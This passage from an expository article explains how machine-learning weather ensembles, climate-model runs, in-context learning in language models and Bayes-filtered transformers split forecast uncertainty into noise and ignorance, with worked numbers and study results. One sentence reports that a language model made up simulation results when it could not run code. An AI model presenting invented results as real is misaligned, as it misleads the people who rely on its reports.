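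Far enough ahead, a forecast loses almost all information about the starting weather, and its trajectories look like random days from the same season. The ratio is then close to 1 as long as the model's weather varies about as much as real weather. At this range the ratio is a test of the model's climate, and differences between members barely affect it.

### Noise that includes the model's own errors

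Like a learned variance output, the noise a network learns through CRPS training covers all of its errors on the training data. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *WeatherNext 3* that the model's spread therefore matches its accuracy in training, which in practice is better than its accuracy on new weather.

Suppose the true noise variance is 3, and a network's faulty rules add a squared error of 1 on the training data and 2 on new weather. Training sets the network's predicted noise variance to 4, but its squared error on new weather is 5, so the ratio of spread to error is $\sqrt{4/5} \approx 0.89$. If several such networks disagree by a variance of 1, the total variance rises to 5 and the ratio to 1 (ignoring the gain in accuracy from averaging). The forecast is now calibrated, but its variance is split into 4 for noise and 1 for ignorance, when the correct split is 3 and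 2. In a system trained this way, the noise term already includes the ignorance that caused error on the training data, and the disagreement between networks makes up for the extra error on new data.

WeatherNext 3, the successor to DeepMind's FGN-based WeatherNext 2, deals with this shortfall more directly. It uses two larger networks instead of four and adds "epistemic dropout", which randomly switches off parts of a network. In training, dropout switches off the same parts for both draws being scored, so the network cannot learn to use dropout as noise. In a forecast, it switches off different parts for each trajectory at every step, which adds spread beyond what the network learned. Rasp and colleagues found this important for preserving the spread with fewer networks.

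The dropout pattern changes at every step, so errors specific to one pattern partly cancel over a long forecast, as they do when a random-walk trajectory keeps switching ensemble members. Epistemic dropout can therefore widen the total spread without representing a mistake that lasts for all 15 days.

Sonny-ENS also uses dropout, but its training compares two trajectories produced with different parts of the network switched off. Training on CRPS can then adjust the network until the dropout spread matches the size of its errors, just as it adjusts the effect of FGN's 32 random numbers. Sonny-ENS's average spread-skill ratio is 0.99. Rasp and colleagues describe dropout trained this way as capturing aleatoric uncertainty, but other researchers use dropout to represent uncertainty about the model. The label depends on how training used the randomness, and nobody could determine that from the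 trajectories alone.

A model can also score well without having a ratio near 1. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026), the main model's ratio was within 4% of 1 from the third day on. Removing either of two design choices, one in the training score and one in the network, left the spread too small.

### Changing one source of uncertainty

A more direct way to test a split is to change one source of uncertainty and see which part of the split changes. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) does this with Aardvark Weather, a system that forecasts directly from raw observations. Its encoder turns measurements from satellites, ships, balloons and ground stations into an estimate of the current atmosphere. Another component moves that estimate forward in time.

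The model uses learned noise in its encoder and dropout in its forecasting component. For each of seven encoder draws, it runs seven forecasts with different dropout, making 49 trajectories. Differences between the seven groups estimate the uncertainty from the observations, and differences within groups estimate the uncertainty from the forecasting component.

The total spread was close to calibrated, with a ratio of spread to error of 1.03 after one day and 0.93 after ten. At the starting time, however, all the spread came from the encoder and the ratio was only 0.60, so the spread accounted for about 36% of the squared error. One day later, dropout supplied 87% of the variance, and the total was close to calibrated even though the encoder's initial spread had been much too small.

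Almeida and colleagues then withheld the data from IASI, the satellite instrument with the most influence on the forecasts. The encoder's variance rose by 66–84% over the first four days, while the dropout variance changed by at most about 10%. The total variance changed by between −3% and +4%, so someone watching only the total would hardly have noticed the loss. Withholding the weather-balloon data, which had the least influence, changed every part of the variance by about 1% or less.

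The experiment is good evidence that the encoder part tracks the quality of the observations. Researchers could test the dropout part in a similar way by retraining the system on fewer years of weather and checking whether mainly that part grew. The results do not show that either part has the right size. The forecasts were also less accurate than those of ECMWF's physics-based system. Calling the encoder part aleatoric is debatable, because a better satellite would reduce it. The label makes sense for a forecaster who must use today's observations, but not for an agency deciding which instrument to launch.

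### Fifty runs of one climate model

Climate scientists often run a single model many times from slightly different starting conditions. These differences grow until each run has its own sequence of wet and dry years, even though every run uses the same physics and greenhouse-gas scenario. *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (Gruber, Funk and colleagues, 2026) interprets the differences between such runs as a direct representation of aleatoric uncertainty.

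They write the result of run $i$ at a given place and time as

$$Y_i = \psi + \vartheta_i,$$

where $\psi$ is everything the runs share, including the model's systematic errors, and $\vartheta_i$ is that run's natural variation. Subtracting one run from another removes $\psi$. If the variations are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_i-Y_j)^2\big] = 2\sigma^2,$$

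so half the average squared difference estimates the natural variability. For example, if two runs give 45 and 65 millimetres of rain in a month, half the squared difference is 200. If the model is 30 millimetres too dry, the corrected values are 75 and 95, and the result is still 200.

Gruber and colleagues applied this to the balance between rainfall and evaporation in Spain and Portugal, using 50 runs of a Canadian regional model. Variability fell in drought-prone areas and seasons, and this pattern was stronger in a world 3°C warmer, which suggests a higher risk of persistent summer drought.

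The subtraction cancels any constant bias, so the estimate cannot show how large that bias is. Errors in the variability itself remain, because a model whose rainfall varies too much from year to year will produce runs that differ too much. Gruber and colleagues therefore call the variability "pseudo-aleatoric" and say that their interpretation assumes the model represents the climate's dynamics adequately. They compared their estimates with a reconstruction of the region's weather from 1991 to 2020, which showed similar patterns of variability across places and seasons.

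The climate study therefore supports using one model's trajectories to estimate noise, as long as evidence from outside the model confirms their variability. To estimate uncertainty about the model, climate scientists compare models with different formulations. FGN's four networks share a design and training data, so they provide a much narrower comparison.

### Hurricanes

The hurricane model that DeepMind described in *Nature* in August 2026 also uses FGN. Google's developer documentation lists the *Nature* paper under FGN and describes FGN as modelling both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The model produced 50 trajectories at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026.

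Running 1,000 trajectories instead of 50 makes rare outcomes easier to see. If the model gives rapid strengthening a 1% chance, about 10 of 1,000 trajectories will show it, while there is a 39% chance that at least one of 50 will. But the extra trajectories don't make the 1% estimate more accurate. If the hurricane model has four networks, as WeatherNext 2 does, 1,000 trajectories means 250 from each, and they represent uncertainty about the networks' shared rules as poorly as 50 did.

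The model performed well in the 2026 season. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle. The storm came ashore there, near Destin, as a Category 2 hurricane. According to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the National Hurricane Center had kept its forecasts close to DeepMind's and predicted a Category 2 hurricane from its first advisory.

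In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, names DeepMind's model among the best-performing aids for forecasting track and intensity. He also warns that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. New observations should change a forecast, but if the spread is right, the updated forecast should rarely fall far outside the earlier spread.

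One correctly predicted landfall is very little evidence of whether a forecast's spread is right. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN on tropical cyclones from 2025. They turned each system's predicted positions into a probability map and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. FGN did better than ECMWF's physics-based system on about 90% of 41 storms. It beat GenCast on 61%, a much smaller advantage than on global targets, where it beat GenCast on 99.9%.

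FGN's spread was less reliable around cyclones than its global ratio suggests. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the observed value among the trajectories' values. In a calibrated forecast, the observed value falls at each rank equally often, but they found calibration errors. Cyclones cover about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations, so a global average can look good even when the spread around storms is wrong.

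FGN and GenCast also tended to underestimate the strongest winds. Both were first trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather in which cyclone winds are too weak, and then on more recent data from ECMWF's operational system. The bias remained after the second stage, although it was smaller than ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the ERA5 data still influence the forecasts.

If that is the cause, training more FGN networks with new seeds would not reveal the problem, because they would all learn from the same weak winds. DeepMind's dedicated hurricane model also trains on records of nearly 5,000 storms, which contain information about wind strength that ERA5 lacks.

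## Whether trained sequence models meet the conditions

A single sequence model can show what the data leave unknown only if it updates on its own simulated observations as it should on real ones. The counting model for wet days does this exactly. A trained network at best approximates this updating, so researchers have to test how closely it does so, which they can do using only its outputs.

One test is the martingale condition, which requires that a model's forecast stay the same on average when it conditions on its own simulated data. A model can meet this condition and still misstate its uncertainty. Suppose a coin has landed heads 25 times in 50 tosses. One model forecasts a 50% chance of heads on every toss, whatever it has simulated so far. Another simulates one toss at 50% and then repeats the result forever. Both satisfy the condition exactly, but the long-run heads rate is 50%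 in every trajectory of the first model and either 0% or 100% in every trajectory of the second. The standard deviation of that rate is therefore 0 for the first model and 50 percentage points for the second, while the correct value is about 7 percentage points under a uniform prior on the coin's heads probability.

Both models fail a second test, which checks whether the spread of long-run rates shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of real observations $n$ grows. Four times as many tosses should halve the spread, but the first model's spread is always zero and the second's never shrinks.

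### The 2024 tests of language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the martingale test to six language models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the second test to some of them. Their motivating example is a drug trial with 100 patients that pauses halfway. The company could use a language model to simulate the other 50 patients many times and decide from the results whether to continue. If the simulated patients shift the average success rate, the company is basing its decision partly on evidence it never collected.

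In the experiments, the prompt described the kind of data, listed the real observations and left the model to continue the list. There were three kinds of data:

- coin tosses with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads;
- numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1;
- patient records in words, where 70% of patients with a fever had a disease and 30% of the others did.

For the coins and numbers, Falck and colleagues used 20, 50 or 100 real observations and 200 trajectories, each half or twice as long as the real data. They computed three statistics. $T_1$ is the average of the first half of the trajectories minus the average of the second half. $T_2$ is the average of

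$$(z_{i+1}-z_{i+k})\,z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the $i$-th simulated value. A fixed but unknown bias links distant tosses as strongly as neighbouring ones, so $T_2$ should be close to zero. A model that merely tends to repeat its last toss fails. $T_3$ measures how much the estimated heads rate varies between trajectories, as the width of the middle half of the estimates.

The tolerance has to be small because, under a correct model, the covariance between two simulated tosses equals the variance of the unknown heads rate, which is only 0.0047 after 50 tosses of a fair coin. Falck and colleagues therefore argue that errors in $T_2$ must be small compared with $1/n$.

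On coin tosses, most models passed when the trajectories were half as long as the data, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common at twice the length of the data. At ten times the length, which the researchers tried only on the smaller open models, the forecasts drifted steadily towards heads. On numbers with a mean of −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. But GPT-3.5's simulated numbers had a variance of 0.71, which is too low because the prompt gave the noise variance as 1 and uncertainty about the mean can only add to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records.

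The passes on short trajectories are weak evidence. With 200 trajectories of 25 tosses, chance can move $T_1$ by about 2.7 percentage points in either direction, so a smaller drift would often go unnoticed. With 100 tosses the margin is about 1.4 points, and some of the extra failures may occur because the test is more sensitive. Small faults also add up over a long simulation. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from the Bayesian rule at each step, 63% of 100-step trajectories will include at least one departure.

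On $T_3$, GPT-3 and Mistral came fairly close to the Bayesian rate, but the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly. GPT-3.5's uncertainty was also too low when it had little data. An unusual prior cannot easily explain both faults, because a prior strong enough to narrow the early spread would also keep the later spread narrow. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models trained to follow instructions, generally did worst. Fine-tuning a small version of GPT-3 on 10,000 coin sequences improved its results, but it still didn't pass every test.

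### Newer language models

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the martingale test on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They had each model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers left in the prompt. Because each question had only a few possible answers, they could read the forecast probabilities directly from the model instead of estimating them from samples.

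The average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) reports a similar pattern for prior-data fitted networks, whose predicted spread shrank slightly over the first few simulated steps and then held steady. The 2024 finding therefore holds for these newer models, though the violation is mostly temporary. Neither result shows that the largest models of 2026 would meet the conditions, and answering a quiz question with no data attached is a different task from continuing a list of 50 tosses.

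A forecast can stop drifting and still be inaccurate or poorly calibrated. On a commonsense quiz, Llama's settled forecasts were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered each question once. Adding five independently drawn answers to the prompt reduced the drift and restored accuracy to 78%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for single answers. Fine-tuning the model to match its early forecasts to its later ones, while keeping the five added answers, reduced the gap to 7 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that coherence does not guarantee calibration. The experiment also cannot show whether the trajectories vary by the right amount, because a quiz has no known posterior.

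Other researchers try to limit the damage from violations or to measure it. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a method that encourages forecasts that don't depend on the order of the data and filters out simulated data that break the Bayesian pattern. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, trace order dependence to the positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks each item's position. They measure a departure from a Bayesian reference by the log-loss it adds, so a violation is a matter of degree. That fits Cai and colleagues' regret bound, which also grows with excess log-loss, although even a small excess can make the bound large.

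Language models can also reason about a posterior and state it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) tested this with invented worlds, each containing eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior and all the probabilities needed. The models' stated posteriors were far from correct without reasoning, but recent open models came close to the exact answer when they reasoned first. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it could not run code, but came close to the correct posterior when it could.

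This result is much better than the 2024 tests would suggest, but it concerns a different ability. A model that can calculate a posterior on request may still fail to update properly when it generates one observation after another. If a prompt can list the possible processes and their probabilities, a forecaster could use the posterior the model states instead of sampling trajectories. Filbry and colleagues also found that stated probabilities were often inconsistent across separate conversations, though stronger models were mostly consistent within a single conversation.

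### Transformers trained on known tasks

The amount of uncertainty is easier to check when researchers choose the training tasks. They draw a hidden task from a known prior, generate data from it and train a transformer to predict each item from the earlier ones. They can then compare the transformer's uncertainty with that of the correct posterior.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei did this in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (July 2026) with predictive resampling, which they call predictive Monte Carlo. They prompted a transformer trained on coins of every possible bias with 32 tosses, 5 of them heads. The distribution of heads rates across its completed trajectories closely matched the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06. With no tosses in the prompt, the trajectories recovered the prior.

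The main experiments used draws from urns, linear regression with eight coefficients, and Markov chains, in which the next state depends on the current one. The researchers varied how many different tasks each network trained on. For a network trained on only eight urns, the correct posterior under its training data gives probability only to those eight mixes. The recovered posterior matched this one for familiar prompts. Regression and Markov-chain networks trained on few tasks gave similar results, though the match was less clear for Markov chains.

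A network that has memorised eight urns is overconfident about a new one, because a modest number of draws can strongly favour one of the eight even though the new urn could have any mix. As the number of training tasks grew, the recovered posteriors moved towards the posterior that allows every possible task. With 32 urns or regression tasks, the networks first approached this general posterior, then moved back towards the memorised tasks as training continued. The ignorance recovered from a sequence model can therefore depend on when its developer stops training, much as the disagreement in Young's ensemble of coin forecasters did.

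The clearest failure came when regression prompts contained data from tasks outside the training set. The recovered posterior matched neither reference, and Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network follows some third rule on such data or its simulated sequences violate the conditions that make the method valid.

A network that ignores the order of its inputs can still produce forecasts that depend on order, because each simulated item becomes an input for the next. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (Mortimer, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a network with one that reads its inputs in sequence. When data arrived one at a time, the two were about equally consistent on a measure based on reordering the data.

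### Estimating ignorance from past updates

The real data also contain information about how strongly a model's forecast responds to new evidence. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, use this to avoid simulation altogether. Their method, first released in February 2026, feeds in the real observations one at a time and records the forecast $g_k$ after each. The epistemic variance is then approximately

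$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}k^2\,(g_k-g_{k-1})^2.$$

The random walk with an unknown drift shows why this works. The forecast for the next step is the average of the steps so far, and the $k$-th step moves that average by its distance from the previous average, divided by $k$. Multiplying by $k$ recovers the distance, whose square averages about 1. The squares therefore sum to about $n$, and the formula gives $1/n$, the correct variance for the drift. The formula also uses the actual variance of the steps. If that variance is 4 but the model assumes 1, the formula gives the correct $4/n$, whereas predictive resampling gives $1/n$.

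The approximation requires the forecast to settle and its expected drift to fade quickly enough, though upward and downward drifts may cancel each other out. Fortini and colleagues tested two small transformers trained on coin tosses. Both were consistent with this requirement but failed a stricter one that does not allow cancellation. With 200 tosses, the estimated uncertainty closely matched the exact posterior.

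They then applied the method to TabPFN, a leading prior-data fitted network for tables, using 50 simulated datasets for each setting. The comparison included a bootstrap that feeds resampled tables to the same network without retraining it, and an earlier method by Nagler and Rügamer that takes only its first forecast from TabPFN and then simulates with a simpler statistical rule. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value, with their average width in brackets.

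| Simulated data | Observations | Past updates | Bootstrap | Nagler and Rügamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 | 97% (0.39) | 93% (0.42) | 98% (0.85) |
| Linear | 1,000 | 100% (0.25) | 91% (0.30) | 100% (0.55) |
| Poisson (counts) | 200 | 87% (0.07) | 90% (0.13) | 30% (0.10) |
| Poisson (counts) | 1,000 | 98% (0.10) | 85% (0.10) | 7% (0.00) |

The new method had the best coverage at 1,000 observations. However, its intervals should have become about 2.2 times narrower with five times as much data, and they became only 1.6 times narrower on the linear data and wider on the counts. Coverage of 100% for a 95% interval also suggests that the intervals were too wide at that size.

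Nobody has confirmed that TabPFN meets the conditions, because simulation noise made the checks of the stricter one inconclusive. The method also reports little epistemic uncertainty far from the observed data, where one would expect the most. In those regions, TabPFN goes back to giving every class about the same probability. If new observations hardly change that forecast, the method calculates a small epistemic uncertainty and counts the rest as noise.

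### When the predictive rule is wrong

A model can satisfy the martingale condition and still simulate data with the wrong amount of scatter. Let $r$ be the variance that predictive resampling gives an estimate, divided by the variance the estimate would really have across new datasets. According to *Bagged Martingale Posteriors*, from September 2026, a nominal 95% interval then has a large-sample coverage of

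$$2\Phi(1.96\sqrt{r})-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If the scatter has half the correct variance, coverage falls to 83%. In simulations with 100 to 500 observations, it was between 77% and 86%.

The proposed repair is bagging, in which the forecaster draws 50 bootstrap datasets and starts 20 trajectories from each, instead of starting all 1,000 from the real dataset. Final estimates that start from the same bootstrap dataset vary because of the simulated data, and those that start from different ones also vary because of the resampling. The resampling restores the variation across datasets that predictive resampling had left to the model, and a bootstrapped ensemble such as PETS uses the same variation. If the sequence model takes its data as input, the forecaster can use bagging without retraining any network.

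Bagging replaces $r$ with $1+r$ in the formula. In the simulations, it raised coverage to between 97% and 99.5%. But when the model is correct, both parts measure the same ignorance, so adding them counts it twice. The intervals are then about 1.4 times as wide as they should be in large samples and contain the truth 99.4% of the time.

Bagging can widen intervals much more in small samples. One experiment estimated 200 regression coefficients, 50 of them nonzero, from 250 observations. When the noise varied in a way that the model ignored, bagging raised coverage of the nonzero coefficients from 78.5% to 92.4%, but made the intervals nearly four times as wide. When the model's noise assumption was correct, the bagged intervals were almost as wide, but coverage rose only from 90.5% to 91.4%. Bagging also does not correct a biased model, because its guarantee concerns the value that the model's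 estimates converge to, which may not be the true value.

### What a direct comparison would need to measure

None of the studies in this section trains an ensemble and a history-updating model on the same process and compares both with the exact posterior. Random walks with unknown drifts would be a good first test because the correct answers are known. Noise should contribute a variance of 100 to a forecast 100 steps ahead. If the drifts vary so widely that the prior hardly matters, uncertainty about the drift should contribute a further 400 after 25 recorded steps, 100 after 100 steps, and 25 after 400 steps.

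The sequence model would train on many walks, while each ordinary ensemble member would fit only the recorded steps of the test walk. A difference in the results could therefore come from the extra training data rather than from the difference in method. An ensemble of sequence models trained on the same many walks would help to separate these explanations. It would also show how much one sequence model's results depend on its training seed.

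For each test walk, the experiment should compare both parts of the variance with the correct values, after removing the leftover noise from the member or trajectory averages. It should also count how often the intervals contain the true drift as well as the next step, because noise in the next step would hide an error in the drift. The standard error of the coverage would be about 3 percentage points with 50 test walks and 0.7 with 1,000. For the sequence model, the experiment would also need to test whether the forecast shifts systematically during simulation, using enough trajectories to detect a shift that is small compared with the posterior's width.

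The two approaches should differ most when the test walks break the assumptions of training. If the real steps have a variance of 4 but all the training walks had a variance of 1, members fitted to bootstrap samples of 100 steps should give a drift variance close to the correct 0.04. A sequence model that assumes a variance of 1 would give 0.01, or about 0.05 with bagging. If the real drift is 2 and no training drift exceeded 0.5, bagging would not help the sequence model, because every resampled record would lead to nearly the same wrong answer. The bootstrapped members would still centre near 2. So would members that differ only in their seeds, but their estimates would be almost identical and would show none of the remaining uncertainty.
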